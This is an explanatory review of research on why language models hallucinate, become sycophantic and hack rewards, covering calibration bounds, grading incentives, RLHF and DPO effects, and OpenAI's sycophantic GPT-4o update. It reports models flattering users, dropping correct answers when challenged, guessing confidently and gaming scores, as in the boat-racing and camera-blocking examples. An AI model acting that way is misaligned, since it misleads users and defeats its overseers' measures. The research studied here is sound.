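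The bound can be very close to the actual error rate. Suppose the texts are statements of the birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally likely to come up, and none of them appeared in training. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. With no information to distinguish them, the model gives each the same probability, 1/365,000, which is just below the threshold of 1/364,000. It therefore answers "error" to every statement in the quiz and gets exactly half of them wrong. No text is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

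### Why δ is small after pretraining

The bound is informative only when δ is small. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when it forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and δ measures miscalibration in a weaker sense, at a single threshold.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If we multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a number s, we must then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. At s = 1, the rate at which this changes the average training error, −log p, equals the total probability the model gives those texts minus their total probability in the source. δ is the size of that difference. If δ isn't zero, a slightly different s would lower the training error, and any large network can make this simple adjustment, so training is not finished. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 fit this account, since the pretrained model was well calibrated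 on multiple-choice questions and less so after reinforcement learning.

For the model that always answers "I don't know", δ is large because the model puts all its probability on a phrase that is much rarer in the source text, and the bound drops to zero or below. Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text is not enough to produce such a model. The theorem holds however many the text contains, because a calibrated model learns how often people admit ignorance about birthdays, rather than learning to admit it whenever the fact is missing.

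### Facts that appear only once

The expected error rate depends on the kind of fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) covers arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. It proves that a calibrated model hallucinates such facts at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text, even if that text has no errors.

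The reasoning uses a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a collection contains many mentions of birthdays, and 20% of them concern people whose birthday comes up only once. Then roughly 20% of any further mentions will concern people who have not come up at all. A calibrated model produces birthdays for these unseen people about as often as the source does, and nearly all of those dates are wrong. The model should therefore give false answers on at least about 20% of birthdays, though not necessarily those of the people who appeared once.

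Kalai and colleagues extended this result to models that answer questions and may decline to. Their version is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the share of one-off facts, |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday) and N is the number of training examples. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. With sr at 20%, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the floor is about 19%. With ten thousand examples, the third term alone is about 0.9 and the formula guarantees nothing. The floor is also close to the best that can be proved, because a calibrated model with an error rate only slightly above sr exists and is practical to compute.

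In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship on models small enough to control completely. They used 10,000 true statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, to train models that predict each item from the one before it. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, with every training statement still true, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. It did not reach 100% because calibration got worse at the same time, which the formula allows for.

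The same experiments suggest that changing the training data can still reduce hallucination. When Miao and Kearns repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, hallucination fell by up to 40%, and in language models fine-tuned on short biographies the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. Repetition makes the model overconfident about facts it has seen, and so less likely to produce new ones. Developers usually do the opposite, deleting duplicates when they clean a dataset. The mix of data therefore matters even when every item is correct, and developers would learn more about hallucination by counting facts that appear only once than by looking for false ones. These counts can be used to estimate hallucination rates if the model is well calibrated, according to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026).

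### Errors the count does not explain

Most countries' capitals appear many times in any large collection of text, and models rarely get them wrong. Invented references are more puzzling, because publications also tend to appear repeatedly, on authors' web pages, in indexes and in other papers. In one case a court fined lawyers $5,000 for citing cases that a model had made up. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason a model must invent references. They suggest that a network with limited capacity may store titles less reliably than a database does.

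The design of a model can cause errors by itself. Trigram models, an older kind of language model, predicted each word from the previous two. For both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model's only input is "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". It will be wrong at least half the time, whatever text it was trained on. Spelling is a more recent example. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, although there is only one. The model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted the Ds correctly.

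### Why later training leaves guessing in place

This applies to base models, which have only been through pretraining. Later stages of training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", and they do reduce hallucination, particularly the repetition of common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models keeps these stages from reducing it further.

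Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If a model's best guess has a probability q of being right, guessing earns q points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing wins even at q = 1/365. Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points. Guessing earns q − (1 − q)L, which is above zero only when q is greater than L/(1 + L). For a model that is 60% sure, the best choice changes as the penalty rises:

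| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess only if more than this sure | Average score for guessing at 60% | Best choice at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Guess |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Guess |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

Nine of the ten influential tests the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but under its marking guide an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

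Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor a model that gives far more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but deducting a point for each wrong answer would give it −56 per hundred questions, against about −5 for GPT-5-mini.

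A test score doesn't adjust any parameters, so this argument depends on developers using such scores to choose data, methods and finished models. That is plausible, but hard to measure from outside. Training can also encourage guessing directly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning which rewards only correct outcomes makes models less likely to decline to answer, across everything they train on. For example, suppose training favours attempts that score above their group's average. If one attempt in eight is a lucky guess, that guess scores above average and becomes more likely, while "I don't know" scores zero and becomes less likely. This is one case of a flawed reward, and it can occur even when the data contains no errors.

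Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. In February 2026, they tried this on four of the strongest models at the time, along with a safeguard that makes a model answer twice and decline if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered all four models' accuracy (Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%), so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero. With no penalty, they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining.

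### What it costs to abstain

Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding from their theorem that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample, a program that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

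A program that answers few questions and declines the rest is not much use. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) observes that a system can avoid hallucination by abstaining on every input, so the trade-off is between avoiding errors and answering many questions.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) estimates how many correct answers a model must withhold to reduce its error rate. The paper distinguishes calibration from the ability to tell which answers are wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to withhold. A standard measure of the second ability is the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Published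 measurements on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation at 0.71, a model with a 25% error rate had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut the rate to 5%. At 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28%, and the loss became negligible only above 0.95.

These figures come from simulated data, and some of the measurements behind them are from models as old as GPT-4. They still cast doubt on the idea that hallucination is mainly caused by incentives. If models can't tell their good answers from their bad ones, better grading will make them answer less often without making them much more reliable. The experiment with stated penalties is compatible with either view. When models lost three or nine points for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had declined every question. They may be unable to recognise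 their errors, or they may not have been trained under such penalties. Yona and colleagues would rather have models keep answering but say how sure they are, since a guess clearly labelled as one doesn't mislead anyone.

### Could enough data make hallucination negligible?

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, by Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), gives the most direct defence of training data as the remedy for hallucination. It responds to a different proof, from 2024, that any language model a computer can run must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, whatever its training data. Suzuki and colleagues accept that result but deny that it matters in practice, because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. If the number 1 comes up half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth and so on, then infinitely many numbers are greater than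 20, but together they come up less than once in a million draws on average. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data and a suitable method, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes.

Suzuki and colleagues use a program they call the Rote Memorizer, which stores every question and answer from training, looks up each new question, and returns a blank if the question isn't there. It works once the training data contains nearly every question anyone is likely to ask. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. Even with only 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible strings of twenty characters. They acknowledge that the amount can be huge, and present the program as a tool for the proof, not as something to build.

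They set aside the theorem of Kalai and Vempala as outside their scope because, they say, it concerns training data that differs from the real world. That description seems to conflict with the theorem, which assumes that the training text is a fair sample of the source the model is meant to match. The two results are compatible, because as a collection grows until every relevant fact appears many times, the share of facts that appear only once falls towards zero, and the lower bound on hallucination falls with it. Kalai and colleagues also say that a model which matched its source perfectly would make no errors, but would need a prohibitive amount of text.

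So the defence refutes the claim that no amount of data could ever help. It is of little use to a regulator, because the remedy is a near-complete record of questions and answers, and checking items for truth doesn't make that record more complete. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) agrees with Suzuki and colleagues that the computability proof does not explain hallucinations in real applications, but argues that they become inevitable again in an open world, where a model has to deal with cases unlike those it learned from. Some facts, such as a birthday that nobody has written down, are unavailable to anyone collecting data.

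### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that independently tests AI models, runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience that deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. It also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it failed to answer correctly.

The rates vary widely. In one set of standings from Artificial Analysis, the lowest were 17% and 22%, for two versions of xAI's Grok 4.20, followed by 25% for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. In later standings, the lowest was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model there, guessed far more readily. It answered 67% of the questions correctly and had an overall score of 43, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore got about 24%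 of the questions wrong, which means it guessed on roughly 70% of those it failed to answer correctly.

A model can know little and still have a low hallucination rate, meaning that it rarely guesses when it doesn't know the answer. A model with a higher rate can give fewer false answers overall if it knows more. For example, a model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses wrong on half the rest is wrong on 5% of questions, while one that knows 20% and guesses wrong on a tenth of the rest is wrong on 8%.

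The spread suggests that guessing depends heavily on choices developers make after pretraining. All these companies train on enormous amounts of text containing many facts that appear only once, so their base models should all be prone to making up answers. Yet MiniCPM5-1B declines almost every question it can't answer correctly. Even the two versions of Grok 4.20 guess at different rates.

It can't prove this, however. The models differ greatly in size and learned from different texts, which may explain part of the gap. They also ran at different effort settings, and each model's rate covers only the questions it failed, so the rates are based on different sets of questions. The rates also don't show how many correct answers MiniCPM5-1B withheld to reach 1%. A proper test would further train two copies of one base model, each under a different scoring rule, and compare the results.

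The SimpleQA experiment comes closer to isolating the cause, because it compares two prompts on the same model, with the same parameters and training data. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions when asked in the ordinary way, but only 1.5% when Kalai and colleagues added an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Its hallucination rate, by Artificial Analysis's measure, rose from about 25% to 98%.

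### Verdict

Removing every error from the text a model learns to imitate would reduce hallucination but not eliminate it. A base model trained on flawless text will still invent facts about things the text mentions rarely or never, though more text would fill some of these gaps. If training data also includes the model's graded answers, then data causes more of the problem, because grades that treat "I don't know" like a wrong answer train the model to guess. Those grades are individually accurate, since "I don't know" is not the correct answer, so the fault is in the scoring rule.

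## Sycophancy and its origins in training

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Unlike a hallucinating model, which usually lacks the relevant fact, a sycophantic model often has it but gives it up when the user seems to believe something else. The usual explanation is that people who rate answers prefer agreement, which would put the fault in the ratings rather than in the texts a model imitates. In 2026 several research groups checked this by testing models after each stage of training. Their results look contradictory because the term covers several different behaviours.

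### Four behaviours under one name

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Its tests and later ones cover four main behaviours.

- A model may defer to a claim in the prompt. The user asks a question and adds a wrong guess at the answer. Even a hesitant guess lowered accuracy by up to 27%, in Llama 2.
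- It may drop a correct answer when challenged. After the model answers, the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- It may echo opinions. The user describes their politics, then asks the model which side of a political argument it supports.
- It may flatter. The assistants gave a poem or an argument warmer feedback when the user claimed to have written it.

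Agreeing with false claims and praising the user are at least partly separate behaviours inside the model. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal activity when it accepted a false sum, such as 18 − 12 = 5, with its activity when it did not. Adding the difference to the model's activity while it was answering made it accept more false claims, but barely changed how often it accepted true ones or praised the user. They could increase or reduce praise on its own in the same way. A model that has been corrected for false agreement may therefore still flatter users. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work and involves no change of position.

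Agreement is often the right response, so how often a model agrees is a poor measure of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the model should have corrected or doubted the user's claim.

### The case against the raters

Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause of sycophancy in the human ratings of HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

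"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison is a little unfair, because the correction gave no explanation. Against a correction with reasons, the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human raters usually chose the reasoned correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not allowed to look anything up, so some of them probably believed the wrong answer.

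### How training amplifies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how much training magnifies such a preference. In the usual RLHF formula, r − βD, β sets the weight of the drift penalty against the reward r. Shapira and colleagues give the penalty the weight 1/β instead, so in their notation a larger β means that training pursues the reward harder. For each prompt, training then seeks the answer probabilities π(y) that maximise

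average of [ r(y) − (1/β) log(π(y)/π₀(y)) ],

where π₀(y) is the probability the starting model gave to answer y, and the average is over the new model's answers. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another brings no gain. That is only possible if the expression in square brackets has the same value for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z,

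where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. Agreeing has a reward of 1, correcting has a reward of 0, and β is 1. The weight of agreement becomes 0.3 × e, or about 0.82, while the weight of correction stays at 0.7. The model now agrees 0.82/(0.82 + 0.7), or about 54%, of the time. At β = 2, it would agree 76% of the time.

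If both answers earn the same reward, both weights grow by the same factor and agreement stays at 30%. If correcting earns 1 and agreeing earns 0, agreement falls to 14%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation "can amplify but does not create" the bias, which has to come from the reward. If the starting model never agreed with the false belief, however, agreement would stay at zero under any reward, because there would be no weight to multiply.

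Under the usual way of fitting a reward model, a reward gap of 1 means that the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of comparisons. So agreement rises from 30% to 54% even if raters pick the agreeing answer over the correcting one only about three times in four.

Average reward can be a poor guide to the effects of strong training. Suppose every correction receives a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers receive 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, receives 5. Corrections have the higher average, 1 against 0.5, so a developer who checked only the averages would expect training to reduce agreement. Under weak training (β = 0.1), agreement does fall slightly, from 30% to 29%. Under stronger training (β = 1), it rises to 71%, because the rare charming answers become much more common.

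To see how common such gaps are, the researchers added a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

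The same reward model can make a model more sycophantic on some questions and less on others, so the overall result depends on the mix of questions. This fits what Sharma and colleagues saw in Claude 2, where some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning and others did not. They also saw sycophancy at the start of reinforcement learning, and suspected that pretraining and fine-tuning had contributed.

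The formula also suggests subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, without changing the ratings. In the example, a penalty of exactly 1 brings agreement back down to 30% but no lower, because the aim is only to stop training from increasing it. This remedy also needs software that reliably recognises agreement, which is difficult when the agreement is implicit.

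### How much raters favour agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured raters' preference for agreeable answers in three datasets and found it weak. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points, with the rest tied. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries.

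Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When users were wrong, the datasets differed sharply. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, preferred answers were 23.4 points more agreeable than rejected ones in Chatbot Arena, but 2.3 points less agreeable in Community Alignment. How much raters prefer agreement therefore seems to depend on who they are and what a project asks them to do. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found something similar on a smaller scale in requests for personal advice. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they accepted the user's framing of the problem no more often than rejected answers did.

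Accurate ratings can still train a model to be sycophantic. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will correctly prefer agreement most of the time, and a model may learn that agreement itself earns reward. Removing incorrect ratings can't fix this, because there are none. The dataset has too few cases where the user is mistaken and raters prefer a correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest rebalancing preference data for this reason, though they did not train a model on rebalanced data to see whether it helps.

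Their second experiment used no human raters. The researchers had Claude Opus write grading instructions for twenty values, including supportiveness and social harmony, and had an AI judge use them to reward a small Llama model. Their request to Claude didn't mention sycophancy, yet the instructions for supportiveness were to mark down answers that "challenge the user's position". After 1,000 steps, models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, against 36.9% for models trained towards the opposite values and 37.9% under neutral instructions. The effect plainly came from the grading instructions, but it is small, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to produce it.

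### Sycophancy before preference training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested the standard account directly. They took three model families whose developers had published a version from each training stage, and ran three tests on each version. In the first, a user argues against a correct answer more and more forcefully. The second measures how often the model sides with the user's stated opinions. The third uses the *ELEPHANT* measures of how far a model protects the user's self-image. On each test, a higher percentage means more sycophancy.

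| Test | Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
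| Self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Self-image | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Self-image | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the fine-tuned model already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that most sycophancy is in place before preference training starts, and that developers' choice of earlier data deserves more of the blame.

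The largest rise after fine-tuning came in Olmo 3's last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, when its opinion score went from 81.8% to 93.5%. Its rebuttal score also rose, by about four points. Human preferences are not an obvious explanation for either rise. Yang and colleagues scored the training text from the other stages for signs of sycophancy, but they could not do so for this stage because the developers had released only prompts and rewards.

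The 92% figure understates the importance of preference training in at least one case. The opinion test offers two choices, so a model that ignored the user would still score about 50%. Above that baseline, fine-tuned Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points and the preference-trained version scored 42, a ratio of 83%.

There are two more serious problems. Much of the fine-tuning text came from other companies' models, which had already been through preference training, so it may reflect human raters' taste. And for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, models wrote the answers in the preference data, and a rule or an AI judge chose the pairs. For those two families, the experiment therefore shows what a preference stage does without human raters, and it can't rule out human ratings as a cause of sycophancy.

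### Harmless answers, sycophantic model

Three of the four increases occurred in Olmo 3, which may be because of how its developers built their preference data. For about half the pairs, they used a large model, Qwen3-32B, to write the preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, to write the rejected answer, assuming that the larger model's answers are usually better. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model without a reward model to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

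In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions and challenged its correct answers in eleven ways. The fine-tuned model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time, which rose to 32% after direct preference optimization (DPO).

The researchers found no examples of this behaviour in the data. Only 4% of the pairs involved multi-turn conversations. The user made a factual correction in eleven of those, and none showed a model giving in to the user. If anything, the labels favoured honesty. When just one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

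The sycophancy came from the pair of models that wrote the answers. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred answers, gives in when challenged 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. DPO moves the trained model towards whatever distinguishes the preferred writer from the rejected one, including habits that neither shows in the training answers. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the model gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the labels so that Qwen3-0.6B's answers were preferred. Across fifteen pairs of writers, the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in largely predicted the trained model's rate.

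This is close to a test with clean data. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious answer pairs, chosen by a method that had worked on another unwanted behaviour, did not reduce sycophancy. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons between preferred and rejected answers, so the comparisons caused much of the increase. Six other methods that use such comparisons increased sycophancy at least as much as DPO. The evidence is limited to models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of factual test.

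Blank and colleagues also found that sycophancy fell slightly when Tülu 3 went through its original preference training, in which an AI judge had picked the answers from a varied pool of models. Yang and colleagues likewise found that sycophancy under challenge rose for Olmo 3 and fell for Tülu 3, but their rise for Olmo 3 was much smaller. This may be because their rebuttals included arguments and citations, and the fine-tuned model already gave way to those 60.5% of the time before preference training, which left less room for an increase.

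### What pretraining contributes

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) resolves much of the disagreement by separately testing how models respond when a claim about the answer comes before the question and how they respond when a user objects to an answer they have already given. The tests covered 13 model versions from five lineages, each starting from a pretrained base model.

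They also separate how hard a claim pushes a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Firmness is the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one, log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer), measured before the suggestion. The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%, a lead of about 1.1, while a later version gives them 95% and 1%, a lead of about 4.6. A push of 2 changes the first model's answer but not the second's, although the claim moved both equally. A test that counts only changed answers would score the second model as less sycophantic.

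Measured by push, every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. More credible sources had a larger effect, with base models moving further for a professor of the subject than for a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of suggestions in each lineage on four datasets, and in 196 of 200 cases the same suggestion was stronger before and after later training. Part of the effect is cruder than deference, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't claim that B is correct, moved models at least half as far as the professor's statement did.

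The tendency to give way in conversation had a different origin, in the training that came after pretraining. When the user objected without giving a reason or another answer, the base models mostly kept their answers. Every later version gave way more often than its base did on answers held equally firmly. When the released models held a correct answer least firmly, they dropped it more than half the time. In the Tülu 3 lineage, the fine-tuned version gave way most, and preference training reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 lineage, the problem grew at each stage.

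Models abandoned correct answers more often when the user named an alternative. The reply "I think the answer is B" changed 61–100% of the later models' correct answers, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. For most recipes, the model's confidence in its original answer had little effect on whether it changed, so the models were not weighing the user's view as evidence. Qwen2.5, however, was much more resistant when its confidence was high.

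*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that four of five base models almost never followed a misleading cue in the prompt, changing fewer than 5% as many answers as their later versions. However, only answers a model first got right could count as changed, so base models that handle the format badly had fewer chances to fail. The fifth, Qwen2.5, followed cues readily even as a base model, possibly because its developers had used earlier assistants to write some of its pretraining text. The base models Yang and colleagues tested also often changed their answers in conversation, but in response to rebuttals that supplied arguments. For a base model, a persuasive rebuttal may work much like a claim in the prompt.

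### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product involved a change to the reward. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April to limit the harm and started restoring the previous version the next day.

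OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation for an update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

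The formula from Shapira and colleagues shows how reweighting could do this even if the data stay the same and each thumbs-up accurately records that somebody liked an answer. Suppose the main reward scores agreement with a false belief 0.5 lower than a correction, and the thumbs reward scores it 1 higher. If the main reward counts for 80% of the total, agreement scores 0.2 lower overall, and training with β = 1 reduces its share of answers from 30% to 26%. If the two rewards count equally, agreement scores 0.25 higher, and the same training raises its share from 30% to about 35%.

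OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Whether users liked the model was the wrong thing to measure, because they are likely to like one that flatters them. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs reward from those of the other changes.

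OpenAI also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested a similar effect in 14 models by putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question tailored to that person. Inappropriate agreement rose by seven points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Nobody retrained the models, so the increase came entirely from how they were used. A profile of a different person made little difference. Without a profile, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across the models, so some developers have nearly eliminated the behaviour on this test.

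### Is politeness bad data?

People soften bad news, praise disappointing presents and avoid contradicting a grieving friend. A model trained on human writing learns these habits too, and one could call that a flaw in the data.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested the effect of warmth by itself. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots, had each reply rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content, and fine-tuned five models on the results. The models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly held steady. When the researchers trained two of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations, accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

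If the rewriting preserved the content, the warm dataset was no less accurate than the original, yet training on it still made the models less accurate. Instructing two of the models to be warm, without extra training, had a similar but weaker effect. This suggests the models had already learned to associate warmth with agreeing with people, plausibly from human writing in which the two often occur together.

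Most polite text meets the definition of clean data. A letter of condolence, for example, is true, lawful and harmless. A guest's white lie about liking the soup fails because it is false, but no inspector can tell whether the guest liked it. Deleting all polite text would remove a great deal of ordinary language and probably make the assistant curt, which is a different failure. *FIGS* (2026) makes this point about measurement. *ELEPHANT* counts emotional validation towards sycophancy, so replies written to be cold pass its scorers, but most of them fail a separate check for appropriate validation. Some of the increase in the self-image scores after fine-tuning may therefore reflect ordinary politeness.

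The data may lack enough text that is both kind and frank, like a good doctor's explanation of a bad result. The remedy for that coverage gap would be to add such examples and keep the polite ones.

### Verdict

A model would defer to claims in the prompt even if every text it imitates were cleaned. This deference is already present after pretraining, and it is partly reasonable, since what a professor says about their own subject is usually good evidence. Ratings and rewards can strengthen it.

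Models' tendency to drop a correct answer when challenged comes mostly from training after pretraining. Fine-tuning examples are partly responsible in some training recipes, though nobody has shown that false or mislabelled examples are the reason. Data plays a larger role if preference pairs also count as training data, but Olmo 3 learned the habit from pairs with no visible fault, so cleaning them would not have prevented it.

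Language models begin to echo users' opinions during pretraining, and they do so more after later training stages, including one that uses automatic rewards. There is little to remove by cleaning the training data, because opinions are not errors.

The evidence is thinnest for flattery, because studies that follow models through training hardly measure praise. Polite text in the training data probably contributes. Users' approval is also a likely cause, if training data is taken to include feedback. The GPT-4o case suggests that the problem is less the individual ratings than how much weight a developer gives them.

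## Reward hacking with correct data and labels

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Most rewards, like OpenAI's thumbs-up reward, only approximate what developers want, because training can only increase what a computer can measure. Sycophancy can be one form of reward hacking, with approval as the reward. The causes of reward hacking are easier to isolate when a program gives the scores, because raters' tastes then don't affect the reward.

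### How a score comes apart from its aim

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a program that learned to earn points in a boat-racing game by spinning in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the course. A robot that had to grasp an object put itself between the object and the camera, so the model scoring it wrongly registered a grasp. People also do this. Some universities have rejected their most qualified applicants to appear more selective and raise their ratings.

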